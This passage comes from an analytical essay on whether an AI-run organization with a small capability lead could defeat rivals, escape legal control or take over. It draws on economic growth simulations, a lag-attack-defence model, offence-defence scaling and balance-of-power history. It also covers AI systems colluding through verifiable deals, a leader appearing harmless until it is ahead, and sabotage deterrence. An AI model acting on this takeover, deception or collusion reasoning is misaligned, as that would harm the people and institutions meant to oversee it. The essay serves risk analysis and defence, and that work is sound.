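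In one of his illustrative cases, a and f are both 0.15, b is 0.2 and c is 0.4. Since a × f is 0.0225 and b × c is 0.08, the gaps would widen by about 14 per cent a year if hardware never ran short. But Sytsma assumes that hardware does run short in this case, so the leader can use only as much AI as its chips and data centres allow. With the rest of his values, the gaps then shrink by about 2 per cent a year and take some thirty years to halve.

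Scarce hardware does not always hold the leader back, because a richer economy can buy more of it. If learning from use were much stronger (b and c both 0.9, a and f both 0.2), the gaps would double every year with plentiful hardware and still widen by about 17 per cent a year with scarce hardware.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over twenty simulated years. The leader started with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about half the runs, it ended up at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. That proportion ranged from 39 to 62 per cent depending on the settings. In another 28 per cent of runs, the lead was of the kind that grows but had reached only about 30 per cent on average. In the remaining 21 per cent, it was of the kind that dies out.

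A longer head start made the hundredfold gap in wealth more common but hardly changed how often leads were the kind that dies out. Even with a three-month head start, the leader became a hundred times as rich in 39 to 46 per cent of runs.

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He sampled the rate at which the technology gap feeds on itself evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. About 78 per cent of those runs end in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who accepts his other ranges but thinks there is only a one in five chance that technology leads feed on themselves would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent.

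The top of that range is also a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from published guesses about how much automation would speed up AI software research, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed after others copy its advances.

In cases where a technology lead helped the leader extend that lead, the leader took about ten years on average to become a hundred times as rich as the follower, which means outgrowing it by about 58 per cent a year. The other cases took longer. Construction times are one reason to doubt that it could go much faster. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Robots might build faster than people do, but a chip factory would still have to be built before it could make any chips.

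He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A policy he calls full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains it needs for expansion. Ecosystem containment discourages other countries from using the leader's AI. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the twenty years.

| What drove the gap | Weak denial | Medium denial | Strong denial | Strong containment |
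|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology leads that feed on themselves | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| Reinvested income or learning from use | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 | 19.3 |

When a technology lead was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acted early, and far fewer if it waited. When denial failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. His figures for the slower kind of dominance support this conclusion less well, because strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial there, and a modest delay made it only slightly less effective. Those figures also come from only about 80 runs.

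Sytsma's model treats each economy as a single actor with fixed habits and leaves out alliances and most trade. It assumes that AI can do everything a human worker can and always does what its operators intend, so it excludes misuse, misaligned AI and loss of control. The model can help estimate how quickly an obedient AI economy might pull ahead, but not whether an AI-run organization would break the law.

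It also fits a single firm poorly. Sytsma's follower has to restrain a foreign economy from outside, whereas a government can tax a company under its own jurisdiction, split it up or cut off its electricity. He stresses that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent and does not by itself let its holder coerce others. Even a firm a hundred times as rich as its rivals would need soldiers or allies in government to defy a court.

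An organization could also outgrow everyone else without any breach, and its good conduct while growing would be weak evidence of what it would do once it could afford an army.

### Comparing the routes

An organization with a six-month lead could finish only the routes that rely on weapons or factories already in place, or a raid on its rivals' computers that gains it a few more months. Other people usually decide years in advance whether those weapons exist, how many suppliers make them and who can switch them off. The slower routes give defenders time to respond during the breach, if somebody is looking and willing to act.

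Only the ten-year figure for economic dominance comes from a model, and it is an average rather than a minimum. The other times below are guesses based on the slowest step that has to come after the breach starts.

| Route | Time from start of breach | What faster thinking cannot hurry | Who could see it | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering an AI-run army to seize the state | Hours to days | Equipping the army, which comes before the breach | Everyone, but only once it begins | Guess |
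| Hacking weapons already in service | Days to weeks | The army's decision to deploy them, also before the breach | The army's security staff | Guess |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Two to five years | Testing and buying by the army | Auditors and the developer's remaining staff | Guess |
| Building weapons in secret | A year or more; weeks or months with factories in place | Manufacturing and testing | Suppliers, electricity companies, inspectors | Guess |
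| Taking over a government through politics | Two years or more; months in an emergency | Elections and judges' terms | Voters, journalists, opposition parties | Guess |
| Disabling rival AI projects | Days, for a few months' extra lead | Training runs needed to use the extra time | The rivals, at once if models disappear | Guess |
| Economic dominance | About ten years for a hundredfold income gap; no breach needed | Chip factories, data centres, power supply | Competitors, tax authorities, the public | Modelled, for two economies |

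## Can an organization with a small lead defeat comparably capable rivals?

Even the quickest of these routes can fail if a capable rival intervenes in time. A lead gives the organization some time before its rivals match its current capability. The draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also offers a way to work out how much time the organization needs, and much of its reasoning about AI systems applies to AI-run organizations.

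### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two AI systems that both seek power, one of which starts developing earlier than the other. Each goes through a takeoff, after which it can pursue its own goals and plan an attack or a defence. Lag time is the delay between the two starts, which is the leader's lead. Attack time and defence time are how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack fails if the other system has already finished its defence. Otherwise, it takes away that system's power for good.

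The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The model assumes that both takeoffs last equally long, so they cancel out, and the leader wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as a bell-shaped distribution around an average. They give two examples without units. The table shows these in days, with standard deviations in brackets.

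| Example | Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, quick attack | 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 100% |
| Short lead, slow attack | 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | 0.3% |

With the long lead, the leader strikes on about day 6, and the follower is not safe until about day 63. With the short lead, the attack takes about 30 days, but the follower is safe by about day 18. The leader's 0.3 per cent chance of success with the short lead depends on knowing fairly precisely how long the attack will take. If the standard deviation of that time were 15 days instead of 3, the chance would be 22 per cent.

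Under this formula, any lead is enough if attack and defence take equally long, because the follower starts late. The leader also wins whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, someone who expects lags of months and attacks and defences of days should give the leader at least a 92 per cent chance of winning.

The follower in this race expects an attack and prepares for it as soon as it can, so detection doesn't matter. It did matter in the race between the payments firm and its regulator, because the regulator did nothing until it noticed the breach.

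### Why faster AI makes a small lead more valuable

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose, among other measures, limiting the resources that AI systems can use. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes both take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is safe after 126.

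Growing capability does the reverse. If both sides become k times faster and the lag stays the same, the leader wins once

k > (attack time − defence time)/lag time.

For the 15-day lead this is 27/15, or 1.8. When both sides are twice as fast, the attack takes 15 days and the follower is safe after 16.5, so an attack that was nearly hopeless now succeeds. Dividing every time by ten made no difference to the payments firm's race with its regulator, because neither side had to catch up in capability. Here the result would stay the same only if the follower's lag shrank as fast as everything else. That might happen if better AI also speeds up the followers' research, but they still need chips and time for training runs.

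The model leaves out how much stronger a lead makes the leader, which Bostrom thinks matters. In his example, a project with a six-month lead takes nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and reaches superintelligence in month 12. The follower reaches the earlier point only in month 15. Bostrom considers this a decisive strategic advantage for the leader. In the model, the shape of the takeoff is irrelevant because a finished defence stops any attack.

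Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of capability growth would matter again if the outcome depended on relative strength, which it probably does to some extent. A two-month lead gives an organization about 1.4 times its rivals' capability if capability doubles every four months, but four times if it doubles every month.

### Defences that already exist

In the model, the follower has no defence until it has caught up with the leader and built one. Real states and firms already have guards, backups, disconnected networks and older AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein partly allow for this by recommending that engineers find and repair flaws in advance to shorten the defence time. But cutting the defence time to zero doesn't save the follower with a 60-day lag, because the leader needs only six days and the follower can't defend itself before its own takeoff ends.

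The lag therefore matters only if defenders need AI as good as the attacker's, and sometimes they don't. A copy of an AI model on a disconnected drive in a vault is about as safe from a brilliant hacker as from a mediocre one. But a payment network has to stay online, so an attacker with better AI may well find a way in that the defender's AI would have missed. The lead gives the attacker no advantage if existing defences can stop the new attacks, but the danger the model describes remains if they stop only the old ones.

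An attack in the model must also have a permanent effect, so a raid that sets rivals back by a few months would not qualify. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also say that the model suits conflicts between AI systems (which they picture as a kind of cyber warfare) better than conflicts between AI and people. It can help in judging whether the payments firm could disable a rival processor's AI, but is little help in judging whether the firm could defy a court.

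### Whether the leader would attack

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first assume that the leader attacks, then let each side choose the option with the highest expected value, so the leader attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds the break-even probability. They value victory far above peace partly because a follower left alone might overtake the leader and attack. The follower nearly always defends, since losing after an attempted defence is no worse than losing without one.

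Their conclusion that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty holds when the lead is large but not when it is small. The earlier starting values were 100 for good conduct, 1,000 for entrenchment and nothing after failure. With those values, an attack with a 92 per cent chance of winning is worth 920, and to deter it, failure would have to leave the leader worse off than good conduct by more than a hundred times the value of good conduct. At the 0.3 per cent chance that came with the 15-day lead, the leader would attack only if failure left it less than about 3 worse off than good conduct.

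Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider a leader that defends and a follower that attacks. The follower's attack works only if

attack time + lag time < defence time,

because the leader has had the whole lag to prepare. A follower is therefore unlikely to try. They also think that a leader is unlikely to settle for defence, since after a failed attack it is in roughly the same position as after a successful defence, facing a hostile rival that it has not beaten. That would not be true of a firm with a court above it. A failed attacker could lose its licence, and a firm that had only defended itself would keep it.

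### Not knowing who is ahead

An organization may not know that it is in the lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an AI that is certain the gap is six months but only half sure that it is the one in front. Its own attack then looks less likely to succeed and an attack by somebody else looks more likely, so defence becomes more attractive. They recommend keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's abilities and about their own position.

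How much this helps depends on the chance of winning an organization needs before it will attack. Suppose it would certainly win if it were ahead and certainly lose if it were behind. If it is 50 per cent sure it is ahead, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which is more than the 10 per cent it needs with the starting values or the one in three the payments firm needs. If eleven organizations each think they are all equally likely to be ahead, each has a 9 per cent chance, so none of them attacks at a 10 per cent threshold.

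The advice also assumes that a defence can be ready in time. If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, an organization that is behind will lose to the leader's attack whatever it does. Uncertainty then gives it little reason to spend time on defence, and only the penalty for failure deters it from attacking. Secrecy could also lead AI systems to misjudge one another's strength, as Russia misjudged Japan's in 1904.

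### Many rivals

An organization with several rivals has to defeat every one that could still punish it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that each extra rival adds another race to win and divides the attacker's resources. If the leader in the 60-day example attacks rivals one at a time, at six days each, it can disable ten of them by day 60. The eleventh becomes safe on day 63, three days before the leader could disable it. An AI-run organization could avoid this delay by attacking all its rivals at once, if it had enough chips to run that many copies of its AI.

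The next table assumes that the leader has a 90 per cent chance against any one rival.

| Rivals to beat | Chance of beating all, if each falls independently | Chance of beating all, if they share one weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 90% |

With a break-even probability of 10 per cent, the leader would be deterred by 22 or more independent rivals. The payments firm, which needs a one in three chance, would be deterred by 11. If entrenchment became so valuable that a 2 per cent chance was enough, it would take 38 rivals to deter an attack.

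Rivals that share a weakness are little harder to defeat than a single rival. Even a small risk of a shared weakness limits how much adding rivals can reduce the leader's chance of defeating them all. If there is a one in ten chance that a single method works against everybody, and otherwise each rival falls independently, the leader has a 14 per cent chance of defeating 30 rivals, and adding more would never bring that below 10 per cent. AI-run firms that all rent the same model or use the same cloud service could be in this position without realizing it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have different vulnerabilities as well as to be numerous.

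The protection that comes from having many rivals also shrinks quickly as the leader becomes more capable. If the leader has a 50 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, four rivals reduce its chance of defeating them all to below 10 per cent. At 90 per cent it takes 22 rivals, and at 99 per cent it takes 230. There are unlikely to be 230 organizations at the frontier of AI, though there may be that many courts, banks and governments able to punish a firm.

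The calculation assumes that a single survivor can still punish the attacker. If two survivors out of twenty would be too weak to do so, the leader can miss up to two rivals and still succeed, and its chance of success rises from 12 per cent to 68 per cent. For example, a small payment processor that escaped the attack could keep its own customers but could not shut down the payments firm.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that more AI projects would make people safer overall. Having more projects makes it harder to agree not to build dangerous AI at all, and harder to find and disable a dangerous system. If the systems have different designs, it may also be harder to give them all acceptable aims by one method.

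### How long leads last

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

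Those seven weeks are the time until any better model appeared, so a company's lead over its rivals was longer if the better model was its own. Still, the figures suggest that leads have usually lasted weeks or months, and that several developers are close in capability.

A seven-week lead would be enough for the 30-day attack in the table, which needs a lead of more than 27 days against a three-day defence. It would also be enough for the routes that use an army's existing weapons, if the guessed times for them are right. Slower routes would give rivals time to catch up.

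Some defenders are further behind than the leader's closest competitors. A regulator that is not allowed to send its files to an outside company might have to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The gap is wider for hacking and defending computers, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open-weight model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The regulator could rent a better model instead, but it would then depend on the supplier, which could be the organization it is supposed to watch.

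A developer's lead in public models may understate its internal lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before the public release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

If the leader uses each new model privately for three months before releasing it, and its closest rival does so for one month, a public lead of seven weeks is actually a lead of almost sixteen. If the rival keeps its models private for longer than the leader does, the public lead overstates the actual one. An organization that compares its own private model with its rivals' public ones will tend to overestimate its lead, and could then start a breach that it has little chance of finishing.

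### How the offence-defence balance changes with investment

The 90 per cent chance against each rival was an assumption. A real figure would depend on the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can shift from favouring one side to favouring the other as both invest more, even if they always invest equally.

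One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. Each side finds its flaws at random, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. The average number it can use is then

A × (N − D)/N.

The table shows what happens when there are ten flaws and both sides find the same number of them. The last column follows from Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions but is not part of their analysis.

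| Flaws each side finds | Average number the attacker can use | Chance that it can use at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search only a little, they are unlikely to find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, the attacker's supply starts to shrink, and none are left when the defender has found them all.

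Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land warfare. In the Second World War, Germany avoided the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, by going through Belgium, where the line did not extend. In their model, a border has ten points, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at one point. If each army has two units, the attacker masses its troops at two points and gets 1.2 units through. If each has five, the defender can hold every point and no attackers get through.

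A lead in finding flaws helps an attacker only while there are flaws the defender hasn't found. If the attacker finds eight of a system's ten flaws and the defender finds four, the attacker can use 4.8 of them on average, twice as many as if it had also found only four. If the defender finds all ten, the attacker can use none. An organization with a small lead therefore has the best prospects against rivals that have not yet put much effort into their defences.

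The last column shows that the defender's position may improve too late to matter. If one flaw is enough to get in, the attacker still has a 90 per cent chance of success when the defender has repaired nine out of ten. But one flaw is often not enough. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which Garfinkel and Dafoe mention, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. If an attack needs four and each side has found five of ten, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of knowing four that the defender has not repaired. If each has found seven, the attack is impossible because only three are left. Layers of security that force an attacker to combine several flaws can protect a defender long before it has found all of them.

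Both sides in this model are looking for the same ten flaws. But a more capable AI might notice an eleventh that a weaker one cannot recognize as a flaw. A defender whose AI is six months behind could repair every flaw it can find and still be vulnerable to the leader. This is probably the best argument that a small lead could be decisive despite heavy spending on defence.

Defenders benefit when both sides use similar tools, because the two sides will tend to find the same flaws, leaving the attacker fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may lead both sides to more similar discoveries. They expect automation to favour attackers at first and defenders in the long run, if defenders find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. The growing similarity of the tools could offset the attackers' early advantage.

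Running the same software can expose several rivals to the same flaw, but it may also help them defend themselves. Suppose five defenders run a program with ten flaws, and each finds three at random and shares the repairs. Together they find about 83 per cent of the flaws on average, so a single attacker looking for a way in is competing with the combined search of all five.

Defence may never catch up with attack in some kinds of conflict. In missile defence, if each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its missile and there is one for each missile, two missiles out of 10 get through on average, and 20 out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a wall of interceptors, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They are far from certain, but think defence against drone swarms might eventually catch up, since drones can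 hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn. An AI-run armed force with a small lead in drones could therefore be more dangerous than a firm with the same lead in hacking.

### AI-assisted defence in 2026

Defenders seem to have sharply increased their own search for flaws in 2026. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 software flaws of high or critical severity that 21 notable organizations disclosed in June. That was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, a model it said could find flaws without human help. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of the new flaws.

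The partners who used the model before its public release had something like the head start that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend. In their formula, a defender has no lag if it gets the leader's model when the leader does. But Anthropic chose to share the model, and an organization planning to attack its rivals would keep its best model to itself. This kind of head start therefore protects people only from attackers who reach the same capability after the leader does.

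A flaw also stays dangerous until users install the repair, and attackers can use the disclosure to find it in the meantime. Faster discovery may not help a small firm that updates its systems twice a year. A regulator could shorten this delay by requiring payment processors to install urgent repairs within days, though this would cause some failed updates and interrupted payments.

It is hard to tell from the June figure whether attackers or defenders are gaining, because nobody knows how many flaws are left or how many attackers have found. If the 21 organizations' software had 2,000 serious flaws, defenders found three-quarters of them in one month, and attackers will soon have few left to exploit. If it had 100,000, defenders found 1.5 per cent, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model more searching by both sides would still help attackers. A fall in new disclosures while defenders kept searching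 harder would be better evidence that defenders were running out of flaws.

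## Would rivals unite against the organization that cheats?

Many independent rivals are hard to beat even if they never communicate. They can be harder to beat if they act together, because an organization that could defeat any one of them may be much weaker than all of them combined.

Suppose a leading AI-run organization has a strength of 3, each of its five rivals has a strength of 1, and the stronger side always wins. Strength could mean computing power, robots or money. The leader could defeat all five one at a time if the others only watched, but it would lose if they united.

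| What the rivals do | Leader's side | Coalition | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five unite | 3 | 5 | Coalition |
| One stays out | 3 | 4 | Coalition |
| Two stay out | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Three stay out | 3 | 2 | Leader |
| One changes sides | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Two change sides | 5 | 3 | Leader |

A rival that joins the leader does as much damage to the coalition as two that stay out, because the leader gains what the coalition loses. The same happens if the leader seizes a rival's computers before the others react. After one such seizure the two sides are equal, and after two the leader is ahead.

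In Renaissance Italy, Naples, Milan and Florence formed an alliance of this kind to stop Venice from growing more powerful. Venice was stronger than any one of the three but much weaker than all of them together. Duck of Minerva's *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* reproduces the historian Francesco Guicciardini's description of the pact.

Rivals should unite early if the leader is growing faster than they are. Suppose the leader starts with a strength of 3 and doubles it every year, while its rivals start with a combined strength of 5 and each grow by half every year. After one year the coalition is still stronger, by 7.5 to 6, but after two years the leader is ahead by 12 to 11.25. A leader that can predict this has a good reason to look harmless until it is ahead.

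The rivals can do this calculation too, but that doesn't mean any of them will act. Suppose there are five rivals, any three of which are together as strong as the leader, and a contest between equal sides could go either way. Each rival loses 10 if the leader wins and gives up 3 to join the coalition. Joining is worthwhile only for a rival that expects exactly two or three of the others to join, because it then raises the chance of stopping the leader by 50 percentage points, which is worth 5. If all four others join, they will win without it. If at most one other joins, the coalition will lose even with its help.

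There are two stable outcomes. Either four rivals join and the fifth is protected without joining, or nobody joins and the leader wins. The rivals could make the second outcome much less likely by each promising to join if at least three others do, because no rival would have to act on its promise unless enough of them made it.

The example also assumes that the rivals' strengths add up. Computing power and money mostly do, but five weaker AIs working together may still miss a software flaw that only the leader's AI could find. A coalition is probably more useful for denying the leader chips, electricity and customers than for trying to outwit it.

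### How often states have united

Many scholars of international relations have regarded alliances against a dominant state as almost automatic. Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential, wrote that when one state dominates, others balance against it, and that this has happened through all the centuries we can contemplate. Most of the evidence for this view came from modern Europe.

Nine researchers tested the claim elsewhere and published the work as an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book of case studies, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The cases run from Assyria and its neighbours in 900–600 BCE to East Asia in 1300–1900 CE, and include Greece and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas.

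Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system, so an alliance with the strongest state against a local enemy does not count. They found that their cases repeatedly resulted in hegemony. That result alone would have refuted balance-of-power theory, so they also asked whether states had at least tried to balance and failed for other reasons.

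The book's introduction offers several possible explanations for the case studies to examine. One is free riding, in which each state benefits from stopping a would-be ruler but would like the others to do it. Distant states may help the rising power in return for a share of the spoils, while its neighbours may submit because resistance looks hopeless.

Rivals may also fail to unite in time because they recognize the threat too late. Several great powers may want to dominate at once, and a state that resists one of them may be helping another. States tend to fear a nearby enemy more than a stronger one far away, and may discover their mistake only when the distant power has beaten its most dangerous opponent. In the example above, late recognition would mean that the rivals unite only after the leader has seized two of them.

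A threatened state can also fail to keep up with a rising power on its own. It could copy that power's army or tax system, but such reforms usually hurt important people in the state, who resist them. An AI-run organization might reform more easily, since it could replace its model or reorganize its staff overnight, although its human owners might still object to the cost.

Kaufman and colleagues also expect a balance of power to break more easily when a conqueror can turn what it takes into further power. Ancient empires had to govern resentful subjects at a distance, which used up part of the gain. An organization that captured a rival's data centre could run its own AI on the chips, so the ancient cases may make a balance among AI-run organizations look more stable than it would be.

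Victoria Hui, who wrote the book's chapter on China, had earlier compared ancient China (656–221 BCE) with Europe (1495–1815) in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*. She describes similar developments in both, including constant war, the collapse of feudalism and shifting balances of power. But Europe stayed divided, while the state of Qin conquered the other Chinese states.

Hui argues that both sides have a strategy. The threatened states can form alliances, and they benefit from the rising cost of conquering and holding land further from the attacker's home. But a state seeking domination can bribe and deceive them one at a time. The *Sunzi*, the ancient Chinese manual known in English as *The Art of War*, advises a ruler to tempt an enemy who seeks benefit. The state seeking domination can also reform itself by building a national army, raising taxes directly and appointing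 officials on merit. It then needs fewer allies, so fewer partners can desert it and it need not share what it wins.

Hui therefore sees neither balance nor domination as the normal result. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four later books, also finds strong grounds for rejecting the idea that states naturally tend towards a balance.

These cases can disprove a universal law, but they don't show how likely AI-run organizations would be to unite against a cheater. The researchers chose them to fill a gap in the evidence, not as a random sample, and ancient rulers often learned of a distant war months late. AI-run organizations could share information within minutes. That should make them much less likely to recognize a threat too late, provided the cheating leaves detectable evidence, but it would do little to prevent free riding or bribery.

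### Would capable AI systems side with one another?

Faster and more reliable agreements could help the cheater as well as the coalition. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that very capable AI systems could make binding deals with one another that humans could not join.

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each stay silent or inform on the other. If both stay silent, each serves two years, and if both inform, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Informing saves a prisoner a year whatever the other does, so the standard theory predicts that both will inform, although both would be better off if neither did.

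Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. They designed one called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A later design, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for some that it can cheat without losing their cooperation.

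FairBot makes cheating pointless, because a program that would cheat it gets no cooperation. Humans can't use this method with an advanced AI, since they can't understand its internal workings well enough to tell whether it will keep its word. Yudkowsky and Soares add that two advanced AIs could supervise the building of a third that both trust, then hand power over to it in small steps until it could enforce their deal.

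If this works, a cheating organization could get its rivals' help by promising them something in return. Without proof that it will keep its promise, they ought to be wary, because the leader needs them only until it is entrenched. Suppose a rival is worth 1 today. If it accepts the offer, it will be worth 2 if the leader keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't. The rival should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its word.

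But proof would help the coalition just as much. Each rival could check that the others would keep a promise to join if it did, which solves the free-rider problem. Verification makes agreements more reliable, but it doesn't determine which agreement the rivals will prefer.

Whether rivals would unite depends partly on whether they would gain more by joining the cheater. Suppose the leader has a strength of 3, its five rivals have 1 each, and the winners divide the losers' strength equally. If the leader recruits two rivals, the three of them can take the other three's strength and gain 1 each. If all five rivals unite against the leader, they gain only 0.6 each. The leader can therefore make the better offer, and its three victims would have to promise somebody even more to stop it. But if a court can still confiscate the spoils and close every firm that took part, the two recruits would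 gain nothing and lose their own honest profits, so a cheater has to convince its partners that the courts will fail too.

Organizations probably couldn't verify one another in this way any time soon. FairBot is a short program in an artificial game, and Yudkowsky and Soares use proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning, which they don't expect real AI systems to do through formal proofs. Nobody knows how to prove what a large AI model will do in an unfamiliar situation. A rival would also have to know that the code it inspected was the code the organization was running, and would have to show its own model in return. Most AI companies treat their models as their most valuable secret.

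AI agents can cooperate without proof, as hundreds of them did in the attack on Hugging Face, but those agents all came from one developer. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI, argues that people can make it difficult for diverse systems to collude. Systems with different training, information and tasks have less reason to expect one another to behave the same way, and any of them might do better by reporting the plan to collude.

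A regulator could add to that temptation by rewarding the first system to report a secret scheme. Suppose the scheme will give each of five systems 10 if it holds, and each thinks the chance of that is 60 per cent. A reward of more than 6 then makes reporting the better choice. Each system also knows that the others have had the same offer, and if that lowers its estimate to 30 per cent, a reward just above 3 is enough. Competition authorities already break up cartels this way, by offering leniency to the first member that confesses.

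Rewards for reporting cheating would fail if AI systems could prove to each other that none would ever report, so a regulator might forbid competitors to inspect one another's models. The ban would also stop competitors from verifying each other's pledges to act together against a cheater. The regulator could instead hold those pledges and penalize any firm that broke one.

### Rivals that run on the same model

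Rivals that rent the same AI model are likely to respond alike to the same offer. Suppose the leader approaches five rivals, each with a 20 per cent chance of changing sides. If they run on five unrelated models, their answers are independent, but if they share one model, assume that either all accept or none does.

| What happens | Five different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes sides | 33% | 80% |
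| One changes sides, so the contest is even | 41% | 0% |
| At least two change sides, so the leader is stronger | 26% | 20% |
| All five change sides, so nobody reports the offer | 0.03% | 20% |

The last row is part of the one above it. A shared model makes it about 600 times as likely that all five accept, leaving no rival to warn the regulator, but it also makes the coalition more likely to stay whole. Using different models is much better for detecting a secret deal, because one honest rival is enough to expose it, but worse for a contest of strength, where the coalition can't spare more than one member.

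Few rivals would be this alike. Two firms that rent the same model give it different instructions, data and goals, and a system told to maximize one firm's profits may refuse an offer that another system accepts. The real figures would fall somewhere between the two columns.

A shared model is more dangerous if it comes from the leader. Suppose two of the five rivals rent their AI from the leader. If the leader switches the service off, those two drop out and the sides are level at 3 each. If it can make their systems work for it instead, it wins 5 to 3, even though neither firm chose to betray the others. A government judging whether competition would restrain a cheating firm should therefore count independent models as well as firms.

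### Deterrence by sabotage

A single rival may be able to wreck an AI project without a coalition. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat already restrains powerful states, or soon will. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would retaliate.

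In their account, a state that sees a rival close to dominance through AI will try to disable the rival's project, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. It could begin by spying on the developers. It could then secretly corrupt training data, or get an insider to tamper with the model, so that the finished AI performed badly. After that, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The leading state would expect this response and so would not try for dominance.

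Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting an AI project against all this is nearly hopeless. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

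Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their data centres vulnerable by agreeing not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear which actions would provoke which response. They want states to let others inspect their projects, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. AI inspectors might do this without revealing commercial or military secrets.

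A single determined rival can carry out the threat, so the deterrent does not depend on a majority. In the example with five rivals, if each has a 30 per cent chance of crippling the leader's project, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But each state may still wait for another to attack, because the attacker bears all the retaliation while the others share the benefit.

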